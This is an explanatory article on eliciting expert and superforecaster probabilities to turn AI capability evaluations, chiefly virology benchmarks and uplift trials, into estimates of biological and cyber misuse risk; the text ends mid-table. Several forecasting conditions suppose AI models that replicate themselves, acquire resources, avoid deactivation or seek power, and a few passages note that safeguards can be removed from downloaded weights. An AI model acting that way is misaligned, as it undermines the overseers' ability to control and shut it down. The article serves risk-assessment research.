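# Asking experts and forecasters to estimate AI misuse risk from evaluation results

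## Why a test score needs human judgement before it becomes a risk estimate

AI developers and government institutes test new AI models for abilities that could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. These tests, called capability evaluations, measure what a model can do, or can help a person do, in a domain that matters for safety. The people who decide on a release, a safeguard or a law need to know how likely the harm is and how much the model adds to it, which no test measures. One way to estimate this is to ask subject experts, and people with a record of good forecasts, how probable a specific harm would be if a specific test result held. Most of the work that does this for AI dates from 2025 and 2026, but the technique is much older and comes from military planning and nuclear safety.

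### What an evaluation reports

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes three main kinds of misuse evaluation: automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials.

An automated assessment is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of scored questions. A prominent one in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which compares models with expert virologists on troubleshooting virology experiments. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of about 52% for leading models and about 22% for the experts. That gap may be alarming, but the scores measure only the share of questions answered correctly. They don't measure hands-on skill or whether a beginner could get the same answers from the model and use them.

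In expert red-teaming, people play the attacker, typically by writing a plan with the model's help, and judges rate the result. An uplift trial comes closer to real conditions. It measures uplift, the improvement in a person's or group's performance that comes from access to an AI model, by giving only some participants access. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial in a working laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks modelled on the construction of a virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI models and the internet (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%).

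Only nine participants finished, so the trial provided little evidence about completion. The researchers later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI help could therefore have slightly reduced success or more than doubled it. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which newer models have since overtaken.

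Even if a trial gave a firm answer, it would leave open a question that Righetti (2025) poses in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*: if an AI system enabled 10% more science graduates to synthesise an influenza virus, how much more likely would a major epidemic be? The answer depends on how many people already have the skill, how many of them would ever want to use it, how many the police would stop, and whether an outbreak would spread, none of which a laboratory trial measures.

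In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) criticize AI companies' safety frameworks for setting thresholds for capabilities rather than risks. They calculate risk by multiplying three terms: how often someone starts an attack, the probability that the attempt gets through every necessary step, and the harm if it does. An evaluation mostly helps estimate the second term, and usually only part of it.

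The effect of a model's help on overall risk depends on which stage of an attack it helps with. Suppose one stage of a hypothetical attack succeeds 40% of the time, and all the other stages together succeed once in 10,000 tries. A model that doubles the success rate of the 40% stage doubles the chance of the whole attack, from 0.4 to 0.8 in 10,000. Whether that is a large increase in risk depends on how many people try. Because no stage can succeed more than 100% of the time, further help with this one can raise the overall chance to at most 1 in 10,000, however high the benchmark score climbs. Anterola and colleagues find that existing biological evaluations disproportionately test the early stages, where the barrier is information, and that some of the later physical stages have no agreed test. They add that laboratory automation and biological design tools are lowering the later barriers,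 so any reassurance those barriers offer is temporary.

The test also doesn't measure safeguards. Hong and colleagues gave participants models with the safety classifiers switched off, which is sensible for measuring capability but differs from what the public gets. If anyone can download a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards. Two models with the same score can therefore carry quite different risks.

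The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the main evidence gap for biological and chemical weapons is in translating demonstrated capabilities into risk estimates, and that it is unclear whether current evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk. Either error can result from the inference gap, which is the difference between what an evaluation measures and the real-world ability that matters for harm.

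### Asking people under fixed rules

Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for getting probabilities from people, recording their reasons and combining their answers. An early case comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close military ties. In the early 1950s, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven specialists how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further rounds of questionnaires they ranged from 167 to 360, though nobody could check whether the true number was in that range.

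Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described the Delphi procedure in the open literature. Panellists give estimates, see each other's answers and reasons, and then estimate again. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, explained the design as a remedy for a problem with committees. Research on small groups had found that the member who talks most tends to sway the group, and that this influence has no significant correlation with competence. Delphi panellists therefore answer anonymously, the organisers control the feedback, and a statistic such as the median represents the group's answer, so the panellists don't have to agree. Murray and colleagues use a descendant of Delphi called the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which also combines answers by calculation and does not seek consensus.

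The early evidence for the Delphi method was modest. Dalkey had ten graduate students answer almanac-type questions, half by questionnaire and half by structured discussion. The questionnaires did slightly better, but the difference was significant on only one measure. In another experiment, 11 people who reconsidered their answers without feedback ended up about as accurate as 23 who had seen the group's results, so some of the benefit of a Delphi study may come from reconsidering one's answers. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged the conventional technique unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

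Nuclear safety analysts adopted expert judgement because there have been too few severe reactor accidents to estimate their frequency from past records. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) describes the method used in NUREG-1150, the US government's large study of such accidents. Critics had faulted earlier work for lacking principles, and the new method required a deliberately diverse panel, training against known biases and full documentation. Later panels estimated how often a reactor would lose its coolant and how likely a volcanic event was at a proposed waste site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) recommends expert elicitation where data are sparse or a problem is too complex to model accurately. It also warns that elicitation is no substitute for collecting data and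 does not necessarily create knowledge.

How far the nuclear precedent applies to AI misuse is debatable. A reactor panel can draw on materials science and operating records, and it assesses parts such as pipes, which don't seek out the least protected target as attackers do. Righetti notes that specialists have long argued over whether numerical risk assessment suits terrorism at all, and that two analysts of nuclear terrorism reached vastly different conclusions from similar models. The nuclear experience is a good reason to follow the procedure carefully, but it is much weaker evidence that the resulting numbers will be accurate when the hazard is a person.

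### Baselines, conditions and multipliers

The people who answer the questions are usually domain experts or superforecasters. Organisers recruit domain experts for their knowledge of a subject such as virology, biosecurity or cybersecurity, and superforecasters, who are generalists, for their record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments.

Each expert or forecaster estimates the probability of the harm twice, once without assuming anything about the evaluation (the baseline estimate) and once assuming a stated evaluation result (the conditional estimate). The risk multiplier is the conditional estimate divided by the baseline estimate. Some studies use "baseline" to mean the risk in a world without AI help, so their multipliers are not comparable with the others.

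An identity from elementary probability ties these quantities together. Write H for the harm and E for the evaluation result, and read the upright bar as "given":

P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E)

The overall probability of the harm is the average of its probability if the result occurs and its probability if the result does not, weighted by how likely each case is.

A hypothetical forecaster gives a 40% chance that some model will match experts on a certain test by the end of next year. She puts the probability of a certain kind of attack in the following year at 1.5% if that happens and 0.5% if it doesn't. Her overall probability of an attack must be 0.015 × 0.4 + 0.005 × 0.6 = 0.009, or 0.9%. Her risk multiplier is 1.5% divided by 0.9%, or about 1.7. If the organisers had divided by 0.5% instead, they would have reported a multiplier of 3, even though her beliefs were the same.

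The identity also helps catch inconsistent estimates. If she had given an overall probability of 0.3%, her estimates would contradict each other, since a weighted average of 0.5% and 1.5% cannot fall below 0.5%. The identity also limits the multiplier. The overall probability already includes the worlds in which the result occurs, so a multiplier relative to that probability cannot exceed 1 divided by P(E). That limit is 2.5 for her, and 1.11 for a forecaster who thought the result 90% likely. A small multiplier can therefore mean that the result matters little for the harm, or only that the forecaster already expected the result.

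### Whether the evidence can bear such estimates

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the public evidence at the end of 2024 and found it limited. Four studies had tested whether language models help people plan a biological attack. One, with at most 12 students, had no comparison group using only the internet. A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 each had one, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from using a model. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model without giving the sample size. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, worked on three of the four studies.

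The reviewers also objected that information is an early link in a long chain that includes materials, equipment and practical skill. They knew of no empirical study connecting better information to the later links, and they called for analysis of the whole chain. They also wrote that dismissing the danger from future models would be irresponsible.

Part of this is out of date, because the studies concern models from 2023 and 2024. In May 2025 Anthropic, as a precaution, treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI took a similar step with GPT-5. Hong and colleagues have since run a controlled trial with real laboratory work. But their trial covers only the laboratory work, so the objection about the rest of the chain still stands.

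Some supporters of the method make a stronger version of the sceptics' case. Anterola and colleagues tried to convert the companies' thresholds into expected harm. For cyber attacks, they had loss estimates, breach reports and simulated networks on which models attempt a complete intrusion. For biology, they declined to give a number. There have been effectively no successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era, so nobody can test an estimate against outcomes. They describe what a panel produces as "structured expert priors rather than empirical posteriors", meaning organised beliefs that no data have corrected. They still regard Delphi-style elicitation as the critical source of uplift estimates in biology, because nothing better is available.

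Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of attacks is itself data, because it sets an upper bound on the risk. The bound is loose, however, because even thirty years without an attack would barely distinguish a risk of 0.1% a year from a risk of 1%. The probability of seeing no attacks in that time is 97% at the lower risk and 74% at the higher one.

Sceptics' doubts do not remove the need for decisions, and Righetti expects that people will have to make high-stakes choices about AI under irreducible uncertainty. A company that releases a model without extra safeguards has in effect judged the risk acceptable, and it need not reveal how it reached that judgement. Thresholds defined in words still leave room for doubt. Anthropic has written of its own lower threshold that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes" it. Murray and colleagues add that a forecast of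 "significant" harm is hard to prove wrong, whereas a forecast of a tenfold rise in damages gives people a reason to review it if no rise appears. Putting a number on each assumption also shows where two experts disagree.

This reply seems right, but it supports writing the guess down much more than it supports believing it. Readers can come to trust a panel's median more than any member of the panel would. In cybersecurity, later incidents may correct a bad estimate, but in biology the spread of the answers and the reasons behind them are probably more useful than the median.

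### The order of the work

The organisers first write a question that links a specific evaluation result to a specific harm by a given date. They then choose whether to ask for the overall risk directly, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in a 2025 survey on biorisk, to divide the attack into stages and ask about each, or to ask for estimates at several levels of one benchmark. After recruiting the panel and collecting its answers, they check the answers for bias and for the kind of contradictions the identity exposes. Finally, they combine the answers, keeping the spread and the reasons alongside the central figure.

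The last step is to compare the estimates with what happened. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's ten-step process omits this step and ends with documentation and peer review, which is understandable because the accidents may not occur in a panellist's lifetime. Benchmark results and cyber incidents come much sooner, so organisers can score at least some AI forecasts.

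## Writing a question that joins an evaluation result to a harm

Organisers can score a forecast only if the question has a definite answer. "Will AI make biological attacks more likely?" doesn't have one, because two careful people could observe the same ten years and disagree about whether it had happened. Writing a better question mostly means specifying the harm, the evaluation result and the baseline. The word "if" causes another problem that is easier to overlook.

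### The harm

The harm needs a unit, a size and a period. For cyber attacks, Murray and colleagues use the probability that damage exceeds a stated number of dollars in a year. Even a figure in dollars can be misread. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, how likely AI was to cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse by 2100, and how some three dozen nearer events would change that estimate. One was a pair of AI disasters, the first killing 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage and the second ten times as large. During the project the organisers had to clarify that "damage" meant economic damage, as in lists of the costliest disasters, and not a fall in a company's market value, which might otherwise have counted.

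They also had to decide when AI had "caused" a disaster. They would count an attack by a terrorist who used AI to build a far more dangerous biological weapon than he could otherwise have made, but not drone strikes in Ukraine, since similar violence could have happened without AI. For a disaster to count, more than 80% of a panel chosen in advance had to believe that it would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. That rule may work for a conspicuous disaster, but after a biological attack investigators may never learn what the attacker asked a chatbot. It is usually simpler to count the harm whatever part AI played, and to let the gap between the baseline and conditional estimates reflect AI's contribution.

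The question also needs to specify whether accidents count. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) wrote 75 questions about AI risk, two of which treat accidents differently. One defined damage as accidental if it was "unintended by the groups that designed or deployed the AI systems". Under that definition, a criminal's attack through a company's chatbot could count as an accident, because the company didn't intend it. The other excluded any incident that later analyses attributed entirely to human error or malice, which would probably exclude the same attack. In biology, the usual accident is a laboratory leak, and a model that makes laboratory work easier could raise the risk of leaks as well as attacks. A health ministry might therefore want both in the total, while a developer deciding on safeguards against terrorists would want only attacks.

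The period in which the harm is counted should begin after the deadline for the evaluation result. If both run to the end of 2028, an attack in March could precede an evaluation result in November, and forecasters would have to estimate the order of the events as well as their probabilities.

### The evaluation result

One of the most carefully specified conditions that Rosenberg and colleagues used depended on a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or by a project with similar aims. The condition would be met if, by the end of 2030, either concluded that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. The rules required real-world conditions or a close simulation. The evaluating project would decide what counted as "effective", and if several projects disagreed, a panel would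 look for the majority view.

Even so, "have the ability to" could mean succeeding once in a hundred attempts or almost every time. Avoiding deactivation could mean restarting a copy on a rented server or breaking into a guarded data centre. Forecasters fill such gaps with their own expectations. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that someone who already fears AI will picture an alarming case when told that a condition has come true, while a sceptic will picture a harmless one that only technically meets the criteria. They then give different conditional estimates because they have imagined different events.

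One participant objected to a condition that called for published examples of AI models pursuing "convergent instrumental subgoals", which are aims, such as gaining resources, that help with almost any other aim. The participant called the forecast "essentially meaningless" because the answer depended so much on who judged the examples. Both groups thought the underlying idea was important, but the median member of each group didn't change their estimate of catastrophe on that condition, probably because of how it was worded.

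Murray and colleagues address reliability by stating a success rate. When they tell an expert that a task is the hardest a model can solve, they mean that the model solves that task and easier ones more than 90% of the time, and mostly fails on harder ones. The right rate depends on the harm. An attacker who can easily retry a cyber intrusion may need only one success in twenty attempts, whereas a novice in a laboratory who follows a wrong answer may lose weeks of work.

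Units can also mislead. Righetti's question about influenza synthesis, as Murray and colleagues report it, supposes a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of undergraduates with the skill. If 20% already had it, this would raise the share to 30%, while a 10% rise would raise it only to 22%.

The condition should also specify whether the safeguards are on and who has access. A score with safeguards off is useful for judging the risk from an attacker who has stolen a model or downloaded its weights. For an attacker with an ordinary account, the score with safeguards on is more relevant. Murray and colleagues give a criminal group "full access" to the model in their example questions, which makes the condition clear but probably overstates the access most criminals have.

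The choice of test depends partly on how long the test will stay useful. Murray and colleagues use only tests on which the best models score well below the maximum, since a test that every new model passes cannot distinguish between them. They exclude tests marked by another AI model, because changing the marking model would make old and new scores incomparable. They also require that the tasks resemble steps in the attack, and ask domain experts to confirm that they do.

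### The baseline

Organisers can ask each panellist for a baseline estimate or supply one. Murray and colleagues supply one by estimating the risk without AI from historical rates, incident reports and case studies. A domain expert reviews that estimate before the panel is asked how a model would change it. Everyone then starts from the same figure, and experts with no practice in forecasting don't have to invent one.

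Experts may accept a wrong figure simply because they were shown it. To test for this, Murray and colleagues sent one cybersecurity reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning. He objected to all three. This is reassuring, but he was only one reviewer, and his field has plenty of incident data. A biologist would have much less to check a false figure against.

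Asking the panellists themselves for a baseline avoids that problem, but their baselines can change. McCaslin and colleagues asked a small group of superforecasters for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average rose from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in a survey begun the following February, almost entirely because two people had raised their estimates about fourfold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, which contain individual answers from the project with 22 participants, some people's baselines changed from one condition to the next. Dividing this month's conditional estimate by last year's baseline would produce a risk multiplier that none of the panellists believes. Organisers should therefore ask for the baseline and the conditional estimate in the same sitting.

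They can then immediately check whether the answers contradict each other. McCaslin and colleagues programmed their survey to flag inconsistent answers and ask respondents to revise them.

### Learning that a result occurred, and bringing it about

When a forecaster learns that a model has passed a virology test, her estimate of the probability of an attack may rise partly for reasons the test didn't measure. A model that good at virology is probably also better at planning, coding and explaining, and competing models are probably not far behind.

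Rosenberg and colleagues found an ambiguity in their prompt, which asked for the probability of catastrophe "conditional on" an event. Participants could read it as "all-else-equal", which counts only what the event would cause, or as "all-things-considered", which also counts what the event would reveal about the world. Most seem to have read it the second way. The organisers' example is new AI regulation, which might make AI safer but still raise a forecaster's estimate, because governments that pass strict rules have probably seen something alarming. The organisers concluded that they could say little about whether participants thought the events themselves were good or bad.

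Reading a condition as evidence can even reverse its apparent meaning. McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters to suppose that by 2070 no AI system would be both highly capable and aligned (acting as people intend). On average, this lowered their estimates of extinction risk by about a fifth, even though the condition sounds like bad news. They may have reasoned that a world without such a system would probably have no highly capable AI of any kind.

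A hypothetical forecaster can show the size of the problem. She thinks fast and slow AI progress equally likely. She gives a certain virology score an 80% chance of occurring if progress is fast and 20% if it is slow. Her probabilities for a biological attack in the following year are:

| | Models have the tested skill | Models lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast AI progress | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Slow AI progress | 0.8% | 0.4% |

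If she learns that a model has reached the score, she thinks fast progress is 80% likely, and her estimate of the risk becomes 0.8 × 2.0% + 0.2 × 0.8% = 1.76%. If she learns that no model has reached it, her estimate is 0.2 × 1.6% + 0.8 × 0.4% = 0.64%. The gap is 1.12 percentage points, but the skill itself adds only 0.4 points at either speed of progress. The other 0.72 points come from the change in how likely she thinks fast progress is. If developers removed the skill after a model reached the score, the risk would fall from 1.76% to 1.36%, not to 0.64%.

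In the notation of causal inference, the probability after learning of the result is P(H|E), and the probability after bringing the result about is P(H|do(E)). Panellists don't need the notation, but they do need different words for the two. For the evidential estimate, organisers could write:

"Suppose you learn on 1 January 2029 that a model has reached this score. Given everything this suggests about the world, what is the probability that the harm occurs in 2029?"

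For the causal estimate they need a comparison:

"Suppose AI progress in general goes as you now expect. What is the probability of the harm in 2029 if the models in use have this skill? What is the probability if developers have removed the skill but left all other abilities unchanged?"

The evidential estimate suits a government that wants to know how worried to be about a new result. A developer deciding whether to train a skill out of a model needs the causal comparison, which is harder to make. It requires imagining an unusual model that is very capable at everything except virology, and nobody can check both halves of the comparison because only one can happen.

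Murray and colleagues encourage experts to infer what else a model could do if it could solve the given task, and then to estimate how an attacker would fare with that model. The estimates therefore describe the overall effect of a model of roughly that ability. They are useful for deciding whether to release a model, but they don't isolate the effect of the tested skill.

### Choosing which results to ask about

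A panel has time for only a few conditions. McCaslin and colleagues developed the conditional-trees method to find good ones, using human extinction from AI by 2100 as the harm. They interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction, then suggested events that were at least 10% likely to happen by an early date, such as 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee chose the best event, estimated the probability of extinction if it happened, and repeated the exercise for two later dates. The resulting chain of events is the tree. Its links need not be causal, so an event can raise the estimated risk by being evidence of higher risk, even if it doesn't cause it.

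Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of their suggestions became one of the best questions. A separate team turned the suggestions into the 75 questions. For each question, the team imagined how it might resolve "yes" even if the event the expert had in mind didn't happen, or "no" even if it did. They also moved thresholds when an answer looked almost certain, because forecasters learn very little from a near-certain answer.

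Eight superforecasters then gave quick answers to all 75, at about a minute each. The researchers chose thirteen questions for a longer survey, including two popular ones from public forecasting sites, and later added more. They ranked them by value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change her estimate of the harm. With H for the harm and E for the result, as before, the formula is:

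VOI = P(E) × D(P(H|E), P(H)) + P(not E) × D(P(H|not E), P(H))

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability p is from an old probability q. It is zero when the two are equal. The formula weights the change in belief that would follow each answer by how likely the person thinks that answer is. A dramatic event she considers almost impossible therefore scores low, and so does a likely event that would barely change her belief.

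Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate would be 28% if that happened and 15.7% if it didn't. With logarithms to base 10, D is about 0.0080 for the first change and 0.0027 for the second, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. The maximum possible value, from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would occur, is 0.217 for her. The question has about 2.1% of that value, enough to put it among the better questions for the worried group. A sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute data gave a 3% risk both with and without a wave of AI-assisted cyber attacks, so that question had no value for that person.

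The table combines each group's five highest-scoring questions in the study by McCaslin and colleagues, with scores as average percentages of the maximum:

| Event and deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response fails to reduce the danger (2050) | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs (2030) | 3.55% | 1.26% |
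| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (2030) | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system that has sought power (2050) | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge that pathogens able to cause extinction are possible and will soon be cheap and practical to make (2030) | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| High AI investment, with alignment still very hard and little political attention to safety (2070) | 0.54% | 10.19% |
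| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned (2070) | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence (2040) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular questions from forecasting sites. The popular questions weren't written for this purpose, so the difference is not very surprising. The ranking within the table is much less reliable, because four to six experts answered each question and no difference between individual questions was statistically significant. The superforecasters' top question for 2030 ranks first because of one person, who thought the event only 0.5% likely but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it occurred.

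The screening was also unreliable. Colleagues who knew the experts' views helped choose questions for them, but a question drawn at random from the bottom half of the screening ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030. The interviews' disciplined method of finding conditions is worth copying, but organisers who want conditions that inform a biosecurity panel should have its members rate them.

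A high value of information also doesn't guarantee a better decision. *Value of Imperfect Information* (Doss-Gollin, 2026) gives the example of a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it costs $5, getting wet without it costs $50, and the chance of rain is 30%. Knowing the weather for certain would cut the expected cost from $5 to $1.50, so it is worth $3.50. But a forecast that could only move the chance of rain to 15% or 45% would be worth nothing, because carrying the umbrella is cheaper whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) shows that the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the value of information for some decision, but that may not be the decision a developer faces. A developer with a fixed risk limit should prefer conditions that could move the estimate across that limit.

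### One test score or general progress

A condition can be narrow, naming one test and one score, or broad, describing the state of AI as a whole, like the rapid-progress scenario for 2030 that one expert panel has considered. Broad conditions are often more informative about distant harms. In the ratings by McCaslin and colleagues, a question about growth in deep-learning revenue scored 1.68% with superforecasters, while one about language models and chess scored 0.00%.

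A broader condition isn't always more informative. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the worried participants learned most from the condition that world output would grow by more than 15% in a year by 2070. Its median value to them was 8.93% of the maximum, compared with 1.35% for the METR finding. For the sceptics, the growth condition scored only 0.02% and the METR finding 0.90%. The sceptics gave the METR finding only a 1% chance, but it would have raised their median estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A demonstration of a dangerous ability would persuade them more than an economic boom. The growth condition also had forty more years to come true, which may partly explain why the worried group found it more informative. One member of that group would have lowered their estimate after such a year, because humanity would have survived it.

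The narrow condition is easier for a decision-maker to use. A developer can run the test before a release and add safeguards if the score passes the limit, but it can't wait to find out whether progress in 2030 was rapid. An estimate under a broad condition can't show which product to restrict, but it suits slower decisions that don't depend on any one model, such as how much a government should spend on vaccines or disease surveillance.

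Organisers can combine the two by asking about the test score within each progress scenario, as in the hypothetical forecaster's table. McCaslin and colleagues did something similar with four events, asking superforecasters for the probability of each of the 16 combinations of "yes" and "no", and for the risk of extinction in each. The task is demanding, and seven people completed it. One score and two progress scenarios need only four combinations, which seems manageable for most panels.

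### A question rewritten

Consider a question that a busy policy team might send to a panel:

"If AI reaches expert level in virology, how much more likely will an AI-caused pandemic be?"

A better version divides it into four. Test V is an imaginary set of unpublished questions about virology experiments, run by a named institute.

1. What is the probability that someone deliberately releases a pathogen in 2029 and starts an outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people within two years? Count it whether or not the attacker used AI. Do not count accidents.
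2. What is the probability that, by 31 December 2028, the institute reports that an AI model on sale to the public has answered at least 70% of Test V correctly in each of five complete runs, with its normal safeguards on?
3. Suppose you learn on 1 January 2029 that this has happened. Taking into account everything it suggests about AI and the world, what is your answer to question 1?
4. Suppose you learn the same news, but on that day developers remove this skill from every model in circulation and leave all other abilities unchanged. What is your answer to question 1?

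The revised question replaces "AI" with a model on sale to the public, because a result inside a laboratory doesn't help an attacker who can't get the model. It specifies that the safeguards are on because that is what an attacker could buy. A panel worried about theft or downloadable weights would need a second version of the question with the safeguards off.

The question now specifies a score, a date and five runs instead of "reaches expert level". "Expert" could mean an average virologist or the best in the world, and leading models already score far above the average expert on the existing Virology Capabilities Test. Requiring five runs guards against a lucky result. The 70% threshold is provisional, and the organisers should change it if a trial group thinks the result is almost certain or almost impossible. Naming Test V stops forecasters from assuming that the result covers practical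 laboratory skill.

The revised question replaces "pandemic" with a number of deaths from a deliberate release, and allows time for those deaths to occur. It counts only releases that happen after the deadline for the test result. It omits "AI-caused" because people may never find out what the attacker used.

Questions 1 and 3 replace "how much more likely" with two separate probabilities. If organisers asked for the multiplier directly, forecasters might use different baselines. Instead, organisers can calculate it by dividing the answer to question 3 by the answer to question 1.

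Question 4 separates the effect of the skill from the effect of the news about AI. If a forecaster answers 1.76% to question 3 and 1.36% to question 4, she attributes 0.4 percentage points of the risk to the tested skill. The words "every model in circulation" matter because attackers could still use the skill if it survived in downloaded copies.

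## Asking for the overall risk directly: the 2025 biorisk survey

The most direct way to turn a test result into a risk estimate is to ask people for baseline and conditional estimates of the overall risk, without dividing the attack into stages. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for biology in a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, reported in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots. The median expert gave a 0.3% annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Most of the panel thought AI would not do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, about two months after the survey ended.

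### The panel and the harm

The 46 experts included faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at biosecurity think tanks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study. Of these experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity alone, and 8 in laboratory biology alone. Most (78%) had a doctorate, and the most common fields of study were biology (46%) and medicine (26%). The superforecasters had earned their invitations in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, so their record is in world affairs rather than biology. Both groups answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME.

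The respondents weren't a random sample of biologists. People who work for biosecurity think tanks or attend workshops on AI and biosecurity have often chosen the subject because they think the danger is real. The laboratory scientists may have offset their influence on the results, but the overall medians don't show by how much.

All respondents estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. This baseline estimate was unconditional, so it included whatever help they expected AI to give attackers by then. They also considered thirteen scenarios, each supposing that AI had a certain capability. According to the institute's post about the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the scenarios assume an evaluation in the first quarter of 2026. Developers would then have nearly two years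 before 2028 to improve on the model that passed, so the estimates for that year presumably include the danger from its successors.

The phrase "human-caused" could include laboratory accidents. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey for the institute that defined the phrase to cover both accidental and deliberate releases. If the 2025 respondents read it the same way, both the 0.3% and the 1.5% include the risk of accidental release.

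### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, developed the VCT with 57 virologists. Each question describes a laboratory experiment and asks which factors would explain or fix a problem with it. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), many of the 322 questions came from practical problems the virologists had met in their own experiments, and the writers tried to make them hard to answer with a web search. Many questions include photographs or microscope images. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures a general laboratory skill that an attacker would also need.

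Each question lists between four and ten statements, and the person or model must pick out all the correct ones, which makes the scores look low. Someone who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, would get a six-statement question fully right with a probability of 0.78⁶, or about 22%. Someone who is right about 87% of the statements would get 43%. These figures are close to the real results eWeek reported in April 2025, when experts averaged 22.1% and o3 scored 43.8%. Doubling the experts' score could therefore mean a fairly small improvement in reliability on each statement, though even that may be valuable in a laboratory.

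*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts in that comparison had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resources except language models and colleagues. They answered questions from their own sub-fields that they had not helped to write or review. GPT-4o did better than 53% of these experts, Gemini 1.5 Pro better than 67%, and o3 better than about 94%.

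Williams and colleagues set a higher bar for their scenario, in which AI had to match the best of five teams of virologists. Team members could presumably cover for gaps in one another's knowledge. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $37,000 grant to measure how a group of experts performs on the test, on the grounds that comparing a model with people working together helps put its abilities in context. The bar rises with the number of teams, since the best of five will usually beat the best of two. The institute's memo gives the outcome of the comparison but not any team's score.

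Williams and colleagues saw the survey results before they had the teams take the test, and Open Philanthropy awarded its grant in March 2025, a month after the survey closed. Nobody knew the top team's score when the respondents answered, so they had to predict both how well a group of virologists would do and how fast AI would improve.

Even a perfect VCT score would leave much of the inference gap open. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, Cai notes that the test covers only single-turn conversations, each with one question and one answer. An attacker could ask follow-up questions for weeks, but would also have to notice when an answer was wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested this difficulty with ten people from outside science and engineering, who scored 5.1% on the VCT with the internet alone and 27.7% when they could also use several leading models,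 including o3. With AI they beat the average expert but scored well below o3 by itself. Ten participants are too few for much confidence in the exact figures, but the difference suggests that a scenario about the model's own score overstates what a beginner would get from it, at least until people become better at using models.

The VCT also exists in more than one version. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for an AI model called Beam on only the 107 text questions of a 279-question version, and cautions that these don't represent performance on the full benchmark. Organisers who name the VCT in a new survey question should specify the version and say whether questions with images count.

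### What the respondents estimated

The table shows the median expert's main estimates, with each divided by the baseline.

| Assumption | Risk in 2028 | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|
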